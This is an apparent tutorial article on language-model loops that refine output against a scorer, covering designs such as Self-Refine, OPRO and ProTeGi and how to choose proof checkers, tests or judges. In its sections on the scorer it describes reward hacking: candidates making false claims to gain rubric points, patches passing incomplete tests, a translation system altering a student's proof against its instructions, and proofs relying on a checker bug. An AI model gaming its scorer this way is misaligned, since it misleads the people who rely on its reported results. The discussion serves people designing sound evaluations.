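# Language models that improve their own output against a score: how to run the loop, test it and judge its risks

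## What the loop is and when it is worth running

A language model's first attempt at a task is seldom its best, so developers often run the model in a loop. The model writes an attempt, something scores it, and the model reads the score and tries again. The loop needs no retraining, so anyone who can prompt a model can build one. Engineers use it to speed up code, tune chatbot instructions, search for mathematical constructions and polish prose.

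For example, a shop might need a product description for a steel flask. The shopkeeper writes a ten-point rubric: the text should say what the flask is, give its size, name a benefit to the buyer in the first sentence, use plain words and stay under sixty words. A language model writes a draft. A second model marks it against the rubric and gives it four points, commenting that the size is missing and that the opening is about the company. The first model reads the draft, the mark and the comment, and revises. The revision earns seven points. A second revision adds washing instructions, runs over sixty words and drops to six. For the third, the model returns to the seven-point version and tightens its opening. This version earns nine points, and the shopkeeper puts it on the website.

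The cycle is called the *loop*. The model that writes is the *proposer* (papers also call it the optimiser, the generator or the author), and whatever rates its work is the *scorer*. In the shop, the scorer is an *LLM judge*, a language model with a written rubric; elsewhere it may be a test suite, a proof checker, a classifier or a person. Each version of the description is a *candidate*. Candidates can be much larger than sixty words of sales copy, such as a program, a prompt, or all the instructions and code under which an AI agent works. Earlier candidates, with their scores and comments, make up the *history*, and the proposer reads some or all of it before writing again. Many loops add *reflection*, a step in which a model explains why a candidate scored as it did and what to change, for example "Too long; cut the washing instructions".

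### The loop in pseudocode and symbols

```
history = []
repeat until the budget runs out:
    candidate = proposer(task, history)
    score, comments = scorer(candidate)
    add (candidate, score, comments) to history
return the candidate in history with the highest score
```

In symbols, let q be the task, H(t) the history after t rounds (empty at the start), P the proposer and S the scorer. One round is then:

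```
x(t+1) ~ P( · | q, H(t) )
s(t+1) = S( x(t+1) )
H(t+1) = H(t) together with the pair ( x(t+1), s(t+1) )
```

The sign ~ means "drawn from". A language model usually generates text with some randomness, so the same history can lead to different candidates. If a loop uses comments or reflections, the history includes them alongside the pair.

The last line of the pseudocode, which chooses the version to return, is easy to get wrong. The basic algorithm in *SELF-REFINE* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) returns the latest version. The paper reports that when a task has several aspects, quality can fall from one round to the next because one aspect improves while another declines, so the model also scored each aspect to help choose among versions. A shopkeeper who stopped after the second revision and took the newest text would have published a version that scored six points when an earlier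 one had scored seven.

When a candidate is a prompt or a program that will serve many tasks, its score is an average over a sample of them:

```
S(x) = ( r(x, q1) + r(x, q2) + ... + r(x, qN) ) / N
```

r(x, q1) is the result on the first task, often just 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The average is an estimate, so a candidate can score highest by luck. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) adds two constraints to the maximisation. One caps the tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) that each task may use. The other, a gate, requires that the changed code runs and that the new version does at least as well as the starting version on a separate set of validation tasks.

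### How the loop differs from training and from best-of-n

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training sets and that determine how the model responds to any input. Write them as θ. Reinforcement learning also begins with attempts and scores, but it uses the scores to adjust θ, so that high-scoring outputs become more probable. The loop leaves θ alone and changes only the text that the model reads:

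```
reinforcement learning:  change θ to raise the average S(x), where x ~ P_θ( · | q )
loop:                    search for an x with high S(x), with θ fixed
```

The loop's gains are stored in the candidate and the history, where people can read them, copy them to another model or delete them. Without the history, the next call to the model starts from the same point as the first. The builder doesn't need access to the weights, so loops also work with commercial models offered only as a service. Madaan and colleagues also note that the model in the loop receives feedback on intermediate attempts and responds to it, whereas the model never receives such feedback in the reinforcement learning methods they compare with theirs.

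Fixed weights also limit what a model can achieve by scoring its own work. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* raises the objection that a model that evaluates and refines its own answers without outside feedback cannot create information it does not already hold. It can still gain if it recognises good answers more reliably than it writes them. A scorer outside the model gives the proposer new information, such as a failed test or a measured running time.

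*Best-of-n* is the simpler alternative. The builder draws n candidates independently and keeps the one with the highest score, so in the notation above the history stays empty and every draw is x ~ P( · | q ). The draws can run at the same time, and a poor early idea cannot affect later ones, but later draws also cannot use the results of earlier ones. This makes best-of-n the natural baseline for a loop. If twenty rounds with a history do no better than twenty independent draws, the history contributed nothing. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) uses best-of-n as a control to test whether search matters at all.

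In an early version of the comparison, Madaan and colleagues set ChatGPT's refined output against four independent samples from the same model, and human raters preferred the refined output to all four. The result suggests that feedback contributed to the improvement. However, the loop could use more computation than the four samples did, because it could run for up to four rounds, each with one call for feedback and another for revision.

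### From self-feedback to agents that rewrite their own instructions

The two basic ingredients, feedback in words and a history of scores, both appeared in papers from 2023. Madaan and colleagues had one model write, criticise and revise its own output, and reported an average improvement of about 20 percentage points across seven tasks. In *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) put earlier solutions and their scores into the prompt and asked for a better solution. Much of their work was a search for instructions that make another model more accurate. On a set of school mathematics problems, Google's PaLM 2-L model scored 71.8% with "Let's think step by step", which people wrote, and 80.2% with "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", which the loop found.

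In the same year, Google DeepMind showed that language models could write functions that led to provably correct new knowledge on an open scientific problem. In May 2025 the company announced a successor system, *AlphaEvolve* (Google DeepMind, 2025), which works on whole codebases. Gemini models propose programs, automatic evaluators run and score them, and the better programs feed the next prompts. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in roughly three quarters of cases and improved on it in a fifth. It became generally available on Google Cloud in July 2026 after a private preview, according to an update to the launch post by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025).

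By 2026 the candidate was often an agent's *harness*, the software around a model that turns it into an agent. The harness includes the agent's instructions, tools, memory and rules for checking work before it stops. *VeRO* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) describes harness optimisation as repeatedly editing and evaluating a target agent's code to improve the agent. Lee and colleagues give this job to a separate coding agent, and think the approach became practical only around early 2026, when coding agents had improved enough.

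In *Self-Harness*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have a model revise its own harness instead of using a separate agent. Pass rates rose for all three models they tested on all three benchmarks. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, MiniMax M2.5's pass rate rose from 40.5% to 61.9% on the tasks whose records the proposer never read. The loop still used the pass rates on those tasks to accept or reject each edit, so they are a weaker check than a true *held-out set*, meaning test cases that the loop never uses.

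Weng (2026), in *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement*, describes how the target of optimisation has moved from prompts to the wider context, then to workflows, harness code and finally the optimiser's own code. The last step has led to talk of "recursive self-improvement", in which each gain makes the system better at producing further gains. Running a loop many times is not in itself recursive self-improvement. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, find that existing systems improve their own updating procedure only in limited settings, and that no study has yet shown improvement that reliably accelerates.

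### When the loop repays its cost

A loop is worth running when judging an attempt takes less work, or is more reliable, than producing a good one. Suppose one attempt in twenty is good and the attempts are independent. Finding a good one then takes twenty attempts on average. If a test suite judges each in thirty seconds, scoring takes ten minutes. If a specialist needs two hours for each, scoring takes a working week, and the specialist might have done the job alone in that time. A history that guides the proposer well will reduce the number of attempts, but each one still needs a score.

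Now suppose the scorer is cheap to run but makes mistakes. Out of 1,000 attempts, 50 are good and 950 are bad. If the scorer passes every good attempt and 5% of the bad ones, it lets through 50 good attempts and about 48 bad ones, so nearly half of what it passes is bad. Cutting that error rate to 1% reduces the bad share to about one in six. The scorer has to be more accurate when good attempts are rarer, which is also when people tend to use a loop.

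In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei (2025) defines the asymmetry as the gap between the effort of solving a task and the effort of checking a solution. A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as computing it, and an essay can take longer to fact-check than to write. Preparation can widen the gap. For example, a thorough set of test cases, once written, can be used to check any number of programs. Wei is concerned with which tasks AI can be trained on, but the properties he lists also describe a good task for a loop: people agree on what counts as a good solution, checking takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the score tracks real quality closely, and the score comes in degrees, so it can rank two imperfect attempts.

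A loop stalls when its scorer cannot tell right from wrong, as early experiments by Madaan and colleagues show. With GPT-4, self-feedback raised the preference score for dialogue replies from 25.4% to 74.6%, but it raised accuracy on mathematics problems only from 92.9% to 93.1%. The problem was poor judging. In 94% of the mathematics cases, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good, which left it nothing to revise. When an outside source told the model whether its current answer was wrong, the gain rose above five points. Today's models are far stronger at mathematics, but they still need a scorer that can recognize wrong answers.

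A builder also can't assume that a model judges better than it writes. *The Future of Facts* (2026) points out that much work on self-correction relies on this assumption without stating it. In its experiments with invented facts, models were better at checking than generating only when their exposure to those facts in training fell within a certain range.

Making code faster meets the condition about as well as any task does. The scorer automatically runs tests to confirm that each candidate program still gives correct results, then ranks the correct ones by running time. Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to speed up a matrix-multiplication routine in the training of its Gemini models by 23%, which shortened the training by 1%. The company also reported that, for such routines, days of automated experiments replaced weeks of expert effort. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) includes mathematical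 proofs in easily checked work, since a program such as Lean can verify every step of a proof written in its language.

Diet advice is at the other end. Anybody can propose eating only bison and broccoli, to use Wei's example, but it would take years to learn whether the diet benefits people in general. No loop can wait that long between rounds, so its builder has to score something available today, such as whether a judge model finds the advice clear and convincing. That score is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what people want. The loop will then produce more convincing advice, but the effect of that advice on anyone's health will remain unknown. The flask example is somewhere between the two. The shopkeeper wants sales without returns, which would take weeks to measure, so the rubric is used as a proxy.

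Loops also need tasks where an attempt can fail without harm and be repeated. Most of the systems above test each candidate in a sandbox, so a failure uses up only computation and they can try another. *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents* (2026) examines agents that meet each task only once, as in deployments where actions such as sending payments or deleting records have lasting consequences and a retry may be impossible.

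### The scorer sets the direction

In the six lines of pseudocode, the scorer alone determines which candidates survive. The task description includes quality, truth and people's interests as requirements, but none of the six lines refers to them, and the rest of the loop runs unchanged whatever the scorer rewards. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *who evaluates the evaluator*, compare such a system to a student who studies only for one exam. The loop keeps only what scores higher, so the test defines progress as well as measuring it. Weng writes that an agent that has to pass unit tests may overfit to them, and one that has to score well with a judge model may learn tricks that work on that judge.

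The shopkeeper's rubric awards a point for naming a benefit but none for accuracy. If the flask keeps tea hot for eight hours, a candidate that promises twenty-four sounds more attractive and may well earn the tenth point. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a candidate gains score by exploiting a fault in the scorer, without improving what the score was meant to measure. This can happen without ill will from the shopkeeper or intention in either model. Someone who wants to cause harm can also supply a scorer that rewards harmful text, and the same six lines will select for it as readily as for faster code. Madaan and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that people could use prompts to steer a model towards toxic or harmful output, and that their method had no explicit guard against it.

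## Choosing the scorer

Scorers range from hard to soft. A hard scorer applies a fixed rule, so a candidate gets the same score every time and persuasive wording makes no difference. A soft scorer relies on judgement, which varies and is influenced by presentation. Hardness matters because a loop that tries many candidates will eventually turn up the scorer's mistakes. But a hard scorer needs a goal that someone can write as an exact rule, and most goals lose something when written that way.

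The table runs from hardest to softest. Its costs are rough orders of magnitude.

| Scorer | What it measures | Cost per score | Typical error | Tasks it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Whether a proof establishes a formal statement | Seconds to minutes of computing, once someone has written the statement | Passing a valid proof of the wrong statement | Mathematics, critical pieces of software |
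| Test suite or simulator | Behaviour on chosen inputs, or in a model of the world | Seconds to hours of computing | Passing a candidate that fails where nobody tested it | Code, running speed, planning, engineering design |
| Trained classifier or reward model | Resemblance to examples that people labelled or preferred | A fraction of a second | Misjudging candidates unlike its training examples | Filtering and ranking in bulk |
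| LLM judge with a rubric | A model's reading of written criteria | One or a few model calls | Rewarding style, missing errors of substance | Prose, summaries, advice |
| Human rater | A person's opinion, or a specialist's verdict | Minutes to hours of someone's time | Missing details in long or unfamiliar material | Taste, usability, final checks |
| Proposer judging itself | The model's own opinion of its attempt | One model call | Approving mistakes, or replacing right answers | Puzzles and plans with explicit constraints |

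### Proof checkers

A proof checker such as Lean checks that each step of a proof follows from the steps before it. If the proof passes, the formal statement it proves is true. But that statement may not be the one people had in mind, and most errors arise from this mismatch.

*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of a standard theorem that every continuous function on a compact set (such as a closed interval) attains its maximum. One Lean version is correct. Another omits the condition that the set must contain at least one point, which makes the statement false. A third has nothing to do with maxima and is trivially true, because comparing a point with itself satisfies it. Current systems for translating mathematics into Lean accept all three. A loop that worked on the third version would soon find a proof, and the checker would correctly accept it.

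Such defects are common even in published benchmarks. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five widely used collections of Lean problems and their variants, about 10,000 problems in total. Automatic checks raised 4,833 warnings, and for 398 of these the program also demonstrated the fault, for example by finding a counterexample or showing that the assumptions were contradictory. The variants overlap, so these counts don't give an error rate. Some faults come from Lean's conventions. For example, subtracting 3 from 2 in the natural numbers gives 0, and so does dividing by zero. The software around the checker can also fail. A bug in older versions of Lean, since fixed, allowed one command to report success without a verified proof, and at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug.

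A loop can also introduce errors when it translates into the formal language. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that converts students' written proofs into Lean. Experts judged that it had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps but 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In the most common case, a student had made a small slip, such as leaving out a transpose, so the matrix dimensions no longer matched and the Lean statement would not compile. The system revised the statement until it compiled, which corrected the student's mistake, although it had been prompted to preserve the student's meaning. Because the compiler was the scorer, a statement that compiled scored better than a faithful one that did not.

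Software can also have formal specifications. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) wrote specifications for 500 real bug reports and tested Claude Opus 4.8 on them. The model resolved 95.1% of the issues when it could verify its fixes against a correct specification, compared with 85.0% without one. When it had to write its own specification, it did no better than with none. Only 56% of its specifications passed an audit, and the rest usually covered only part of the required behaviour. To benefit from a proof checker, a builder therefore needs a more trustworthy source for the specification than the model that proposes the solutions.

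### Test suites and simulators

A test suite runs a candidate program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. Most loops that write code use a test suite because it is much easier to write than a specification. However, it misses any error that occurs only on inputs its authors left out.

*Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a case from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real bug reports in open-source Python projects. The report concerned a function in the web framework Django that makes text safe to show on a page. The developers' tests checked only that function's output. Django's code for processing web addresses also needed a change, but no test ran that code, so a patch that changed only the function passed every test. *SWE-ABS* (2026) distinguishes tests that never run the relevant code, as in this case, from tests that run it but check the result too superficially.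 Its remedy is to generate plausible but wrong patches that pass the existing tests, then write new tests that reject them.

Estimates vary on how often wrong patches pass their tests. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites two earlier counts. In one, 12.75% of a system's patches were wrong but passed; in the other, 7.8% of the passing patches from three systems were wrong. Ma and colleagues found counterexamples for about a quarter of passing patches. They compared each patch with a formal specification, so they could catch failures on inputs that a reviewer might never think of. In all three cases, the tests only graded finished patches. When a loop also uses the tests to choose between candidates, the share of chosen patches that are wrong may well be higher.

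A simulator does the same job for plans and designs. VAL, a program that validates plans, carries out each action in order, checks that its conditions hold, and confirms that the last action reaches the goal. This check is exact in a toy world of blocks on a table, because the rules define that world completely. A simulation of a wing or a warehouse is only approximate, so a loop may find a design that works only in the simulation.

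### Classifiers, reward models and LLM judges

For many goals, nobody can write a scoring rule, but people can supply examples to train a scorer. A classifier learns from labelled examples to put a text into a category, such as spam. A reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer they would prefer. Both are fast enough to score thousands of candidates. They are most reliable on text that resembles their training examples, but a loop that searches for high scores tends to move away from such text.

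An LLM judge needs no training. The builder describes what counts as good and can change the description in a minute. The judge also returns comments that the proposer can use. Its known biases include favouring longer answers, answers in a certain position and answers from its own model.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured a more serious weakness. They took answers to 500 difficult questions and had a model plant one error in each, such as a reversed condition or a missing detail. Gemini 3.1 Pro, asked to compare each original with its damaged version, chose the original at least 96% of the time. They also had other models revise the damaged answers, once with a simulated user's comment about the error and once without. In some cases only the revision made with the comment removed the error, so a good judge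 should prefer it. Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred it in 80.9% of these cases when the small model Qwen3-8B wrote the revisions. When the larger Gemini 3 Flash wrote them, it did so in only 54.6%, and in the rest it called a tie or preferred the answer that still contained the error.

The difference probably comes from how hard the surviving errors were. A strong judge may easily spot an error that a small model missed, but it tends to miss the errors that a similarly strong model missed. In a separate test with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, it chose correctly in 87.7% of cases when it had been able to fix the error unaided, and in 72.2% when it had needed a comment. Revisions made without comments also contained more changes of tone and layout, which the judge seemed to reward. This is a problem for a loop because a judge no stronger than the proposer is least reliable on the errors that the proposer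 cannot find alone.

Reward models may share the problem. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) used one to compare the two kinds of revision, and it gave higher scores to answers rewritten without the user's comments. They took this as a sign that such comments are too noisy to be much use. Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that the evaluation was at fault.

### Human raters

If the goal is to please or inform people, a person's judgment is the most direct measure. But two people may disagree, and the same person may score the same output differently at another time. Human scoring is also slow. A loop of twenty rounds with five candidates in each needs 100 scores, which take nearly seventeen hours at ten minutes each.

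People also struggle with long technical answers. Don-Yehiya and colleagues wanted human raters to compare pairs of revisions, but concluded from a small trial that this was too difficult because the answers were long, the subjects varied widely, and the raters could not rule out new mistakes in a revision. The narrower task of checking whether a revision had fixed a known error went better. On planted errors, human and model verdicts agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement). On complaints from real conversations, kappa fell to 0.24.

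Human raters are most useful when they judge short candidates on subjects they know and answer specific questions. In most loops they can score only a few finalists, or a sample used to check a cheaper scorer.

### When the proposer judges itself

In the simplest arrangement, the model writes an answer, reviews it and revises it without a separate scorer. Researchers call this *intrinsic self-correction*, and for several years they disagreed about whether it works.

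*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known negative result. Models of the time were asked to answer a question, look for problems in the answer and answer again. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 89.0% after two rounds. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5's fell from 75.8% to 41.8%. The wrong options in that test often look relevant, and the request to review the answer may have nudged the model towards one of them.

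Earlier papers had reported gains on the same tests. Huang and colleagues attributed these gains to the experimenters' use of the answer key to stop the loop as soon as the model was right. Stopping the loop this way raised GPT-3.5's score on the everyday-knowledge questions to 89.7%, but anyone who has the answer key does not need the loop. Huang and colleagues also found a flaw in an experiment by Madaan and colleagues, in which a model had to write text using a given list of concepts. The feedback prompt stated the requirements more clearly than the first prompt did. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirements into the first prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8%, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1%.

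Newer results are more favourable, though only for some tasks. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) gave five models one chance to revise their answers on several benchmarks. One benchmark consisted of Boolean satisfiability (SAT) problems, where the task is to find values for variables that satisfy every clause in a list, such as "x1 is true or x2 is false". An answer can be checked by reading down the list, even though finding one can take a long search. Claude Haiku 4.5's score on these problems rose from 75.64% to 93.59% after revision, and Mistral Large's rose from 34.62% to 64.96%. On the multiple-choice part of BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, Haiku's score went from 35.0% to 34.5%.

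A revision can mend a wrong answer or spoil a right one, and the balance decides the result. Let p be the share of answers that were right at first, f the share of wrong answers that the revision fixes, and b the share of right answers that it breaks:

```
change in accuracy = (1 - p) · f  -  p · b
```

On the SAT problems, Haiku fixed about 74% of its wrong answers and broke none of its right ones. On the BBEH questions, it fixed about 20% of the wrong answers and broke about 38% of the right ones. Across all five models, right answers turned wrong in at most 2.1% of SAT cases, but in up to 13.25% of cases on the other question sets. By the same formula, a model that is already accurate has little to gain. GPT-4 started at 95.5% on the school mathematics problems, so to break even it would have had to fix wrong answers at about 21 times the rate it broke right ones.

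The two papers are therefore compatible. Huang and colleagues tested older models on questions with no explicit list of conditions to check, where reviewing an answer mostly meant repeating the same reasoning. The SAT problems came with such a list, and the prompt included an instruction to check it clause by clause. Stav and colleagues had two language models rate how easy it is to verify answers to each of 23 kinds of task in BBEH. The rank correlation between these ratings and the average gain from revision was 0.65, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Scores on movie recommendation, which had one of the lowest ratings, fell by 4.3 points. But the relationship is loose. Logic puzzles about who lives in which house had a middling rating but gained the most, 16.2 points, and the correlation for individual models ranged from 0.13 to 0.68. Revision also used two or three model calls, compared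 with one for the original answer, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation.

A model can be a poor scorer even when answers are easy to check. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) had GPT-4 colour the points of a graph so that no two connected points shared a colour, which a few lines of code can check. GPT-4's first answers were right 16% of the time. When it judged its own work over up to 15 rounds, accuracy dropped to 2%, because it rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings and went on to worse ones. When a correct outside checker judged the answers instead, accuracy reached 38%.

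How a model checks its work greatly affects how much it improves, as Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) found in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, using plans for rearranging blocks. Their full prompt for Gemini 1.5 Pro contained the rules and instructions to take each action in turn, check its conditions and write out the resulting state. Over ten rounds of critique, accuracy rose from about 56% to 79.5%. It reached 74.4% without the rules, 64.0% without either the rules or the step-by-step procedure, and only 57.5% when the prompt merely asked the model to evaluate the plan carefully. On an easier set of problems, the full method with a majority vote over five separate critiques raised accuracy from 49.8% to 89.3%, close to the 91.5% reached with VAL as the scorer. The remaining errors were mostly wrong plans that the model had approved.

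Models are also worse at correcting errors in their own text than in other people's. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, and counted how often the model still reached the right answer. On average, 14 open models did 64.5% worse when the error appeared as their own. A model that recovered from 80 in 100 errors shown as a user's would recover from only about 28 shown as its own. Adding the word "Wait" after the error closed most of this gap. A builder can avoid the problem by showing the candidate to the model in a fresh conversation, as somebody else's work. The benefit may be modest, because when Tsui did this with mistakes that models had made naturally, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

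Small models also write hints that help little, even when they can see the right answer. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) gave models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters both their own wrong answers and the correct ones, then asked for helpful hints that didn't reveal the answer. The hints raised accuracy by only 4.4% on average, and longer hints tended to go with smaller gains.

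A model can thus reasonably judge its own output when the task has explicit constraints, the prompt makes it check them one at a time, and it is capable enough to do so. Self-judgement is a poor choice for essays or advice, where a model may come to rate its own revisions higher than readers do. A model that changes nearly everything it reviews is a warning sign. In a word game tested by Stav and colleagues, Haiku replaced its first clue about 99% of the time, and Haiku's score fell.

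### What outside information adds

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested Reflexion, a method in which a model writes notes on its failures and tries again. On questions that require combining several facts, models averaged 80.8% with no correction, 69.5% using Reflexion without outside tools, and 88.0% using Reflexion with them. But another method that used tools scored nine points below the baseline on school mathematics.

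Many builders already have a source of outside information in their users. Don-Yehiya and colleagues collected 1,000 cases from real conversations in which a user had objected to an answer, and had two models revise each answer with and without seeing the objection. Seeing it raised the share of issues resolved from 70% to 89% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 26% to 53% for Qwen3-8B. The exact figures are uncertain, because a language model judged whether each revision had dealt with the objection, and its verdicts on these cases hardly agreed with a person's. It is more certain that seeing the objection helps, because the result was the same for the planted errors, where agreement was good.

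With planted errors, the experimenters could also vary how much the comment said:

| Comment that the model received | Gemini 3 Flash: errors fixed | Qwen3-8B: errors fixed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Only that something is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Even a bare "this is wrong" helped, and the weaker model gained more at every level. A scorer that can identify the fault is more useful than one that returns only a number, provided that the comment is correct and the proposer acts on it.

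User comments need sorting first, because some apply only to the user who made them. For example, one user in the study asked for a pasta recipe and said only afterwards that it should be vegan. A model that sorted the comments classified only 47.9% of them as applying to all users.

### How to choose

The rule is to use the hardest scorer that still measures the goal, and to write down what it misses. This takes four steps.

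1. **Split the goal into parts.** The shopkeeper from the first example wants a description that is under sixty words, gives the right size, makes no false claims, reads easily and sells flasks. One scorer does not have to cover all of these.

2. **For each part, go down the table from the top and stop at the first scorer that measures it.** A short program can count the words and compare the size with the product sheet. It can also compare any number of hours with the sheet, which would catch the twenty-four-hour promise. For easy reading, the shopkeeper could use a formula based on the length of words and sentences. That would be harder than an LLM judge, but it would give high marks to short words in a meaningless order, so here the judge is the better choice. The programs should run first, as pass-or-fail conditions, so that a charming style cannot make up for a wrong size.

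3. **Try the scorer on candidates whose quality is already known.** Ma and colleagues required each specification to reject the original faulty code, and they also made small changes to the correct code to see whether the specification would reject those versions too. The same method works for a judge. The shopkeeper can take a good description, spoil it in one place and see whether the score drops. If the proposer is to judge itself, the builder should also count how often it rejects answers that are right.

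4. **Write down what the scorer misses, and who will check it.** The shopkeeper's list would include whether the description sells flasks, whether buyers send them back, and any claim that the product sheet doesn't cover, such as "dishwasher safe". The shopkeeper can check such claims by reading the winning description before it goes on the website. For sales and returns, someone has to note the date of the change and look at the figures later.

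## Turning scores into better attempts

The proposer has to use each result from the scorer to write a better candidate. Designs for this step differ in what the proposer reads and in which candidates the next round builds on. Most published loops follow one of four designs, which the papers below introduced between 2023 and 2025. The models and scores in those papers are now outdated, but the mechanisms work with any model.

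### Score history alone

The simplest design is OPRO, short for "optimisation by prompting", which Yang and colleagues built in 2023. The proposer reads a description of the task and a list of earlier candidates with their scores, but no comments. If the candidates are instructions for another model, it also sees a few sample problems. One step works like this:

1. The program sorts earlier candidates from worst to best and puts them in the prompt.
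2. It asks the proposer several times for a candidate that would score higher.
3. The scorer rates the new candidates, and the program adds them to the list.
4. The loop stops when the proposer finds nothing better or reaches a maximum number of steps.

The list has limited room, so only the best candidates stay on it. In one test it held 20, and each step added at most eight new ones.

In that test, the proposer had to fit a straight line, y = wx + b, to 50 points. It saw the pairs of w and b tried so far and the error for each, but not the formula for the error. For example, if the error shrank as b went from 7 to 6 to 5 while w stayed at 8, GPT-4 was the most likely of three models to try b = 4 next, so it could infer a direction from the numbers alone. GPT-4 needed four to six steps on average when the true values of w and b lay within the range of the starting guesses, and 38 to 50 when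 they lay far outside it.

Scores alone helped less on harder problems. Yang and colleagues also asked models to find the shortest route through a set of cities. GPT-4 found it in all five 10-city problems but in none of the five 50-city problems. Its 50-city routes were on average 11% longer than the shortest ones, slightly worse than the routes produced by a simple hand-written rule.

OPRO's headline result was the "Take a deep breath" instruction for school mathematics, which beat "Let's think step by step" by 8.4 points. The same experiments show how much wording could affect the score of a model of that period, since a longer instruction to solve the problem in steps to be sure of the answer scored 13 points below "Let's think step by step". A score history can help a proposer find wording that works, but it doesn't show why that wording works.

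### Written self-critique

Self-Refine, which Madaan and colleagues published in the same year, adds reasons. It needs no labelled examples beyond the few in its prompts, and one model does all the work:

1. The model writes a draft.
2. A second prompt asks it for feedback on the draft.
3. A third prompt shows it the task and all earlier drafts and feedback, and asks for a revision.
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 until the feedback indicates that the draft is finished or the loop reaches its limit, which was four rounds in the experiments.

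In one example, the first draft is a program that adds the numbers from 1 to N one at a time. The feedback is that the loop is slow and the formula N(N+1)/2 would be better, so the revision uses the formula. The basic version has no real selection rule, since each draft replaces the last even if it is worse.

The prompts ask for feedback that names the faulty passage and proposes a concrete change. Madaan and colleagues tested whether this matters by replacing it with general remarks such as "Improve the efficiency of the code", or with no feedback at all:

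| Task | Specific feedback | General feedback | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making code faster | 27.5 | 26.0 | 24.8 |
| Reversing the sentiment of a text | 43.2 | 31.2 | 0 |
| Inventing acronyms | 56.4 | 54.0 | 48.0 |

Specific feedback did best on all three, though on code it beat no feedback by less than three points. Another try without feedback added only about one point to the 23.9 that ChatGPT's first drafts scored on code. Most of the improvement came early. Averaged over three models, the code score rose from 22.0 to 27.0 after one revision, 27.9 after two and 28.8 after three.

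The method's headline result, an average gain of about 20 percentage points, hides the near-zero gain in mathematics.

### Critique treated like a gradient

Training a neural network relies on a gradient, which gives the direction in which to change each weight to reduce the error. A prompt is text, so it has no numerical gradient of this kind. Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*, used written criticism in its place. Their method, ProTeGi, improves a prompt for sorting texts into categories. It needs a starting prompt and examples with correct labels. One round has five steps:

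1. The program runs the current prompt on a batch of 64 examples and collects the errors.
2. A model reads the prompt and four of the errors, and gives four reasons why the prompt may have failed. These reasons are the "gradients".
3. For each reason, a model edits the prompt to fix the problem.
4. A model paraphrases each new prompt twice, in case different wording works better.
5. The program picks eight new prompts at random for each parent prompt, tests them, and keeps the best four overall for the next round.

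Keeping several candidates in this way is called *beam search*. With the same number of model calls, it achieved an F1 score of 0.67 at spotting false statements, compared with 0.63 for a search that followed one prompt at a time. F1 combines how many of the relevant cases a classifier catches with how many of the cases it flags are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

Testing every prompt on every example would be expensive, so ProTeGi decides as it goes which prompt to test next. One of its rules picks the prompt p with the highest value of

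```
Q(p) + c · sqrt( log t / N(p) )
```

Q(p) is the prompt's estimated score so far, N(p) is the number of examples it has already run on, t counts the testing steps, and c sets how much weight uncertainty gets. The second term is large for prompts with few tests, so the rule tests promising new prompts again and stops testing those that keep failing. On a task of recognising attempts to get round an AI system's safeguards, this rule reached 0.85 with an average of 50 tests per prompt, compared with 0.77 when the tests were shared equally.

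Across four classification tasks, ProTeGi improved on the starting prompts by 15.3% on average and by up to 31%. The starting prompts were not hard to beat, because engineers had written each in one quick pass.

Some edits went badly wrong. In the safeguards task, the prompt missed one example, which concerned child abuse. The criticism was that the prompt was too narrow, but the edit turned it into a prompt for detecting only child abuse. A gradient computed from a single example can mislead in the same way, so both kinds of method use batches and test the result.

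Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *TextGrad*, extended the idea to systems in which several model calls follow one another. Suppose a prompt produces an answer and a judge evaluates the answer. TextGrad works backwards:

1. A model reads the answer and the evaluation, and writes how the answer should change.
2. A model reads the prompt, the answer and that criticism, and writes how the prompt should change.
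3. A model rewrites the prompt accordingly.

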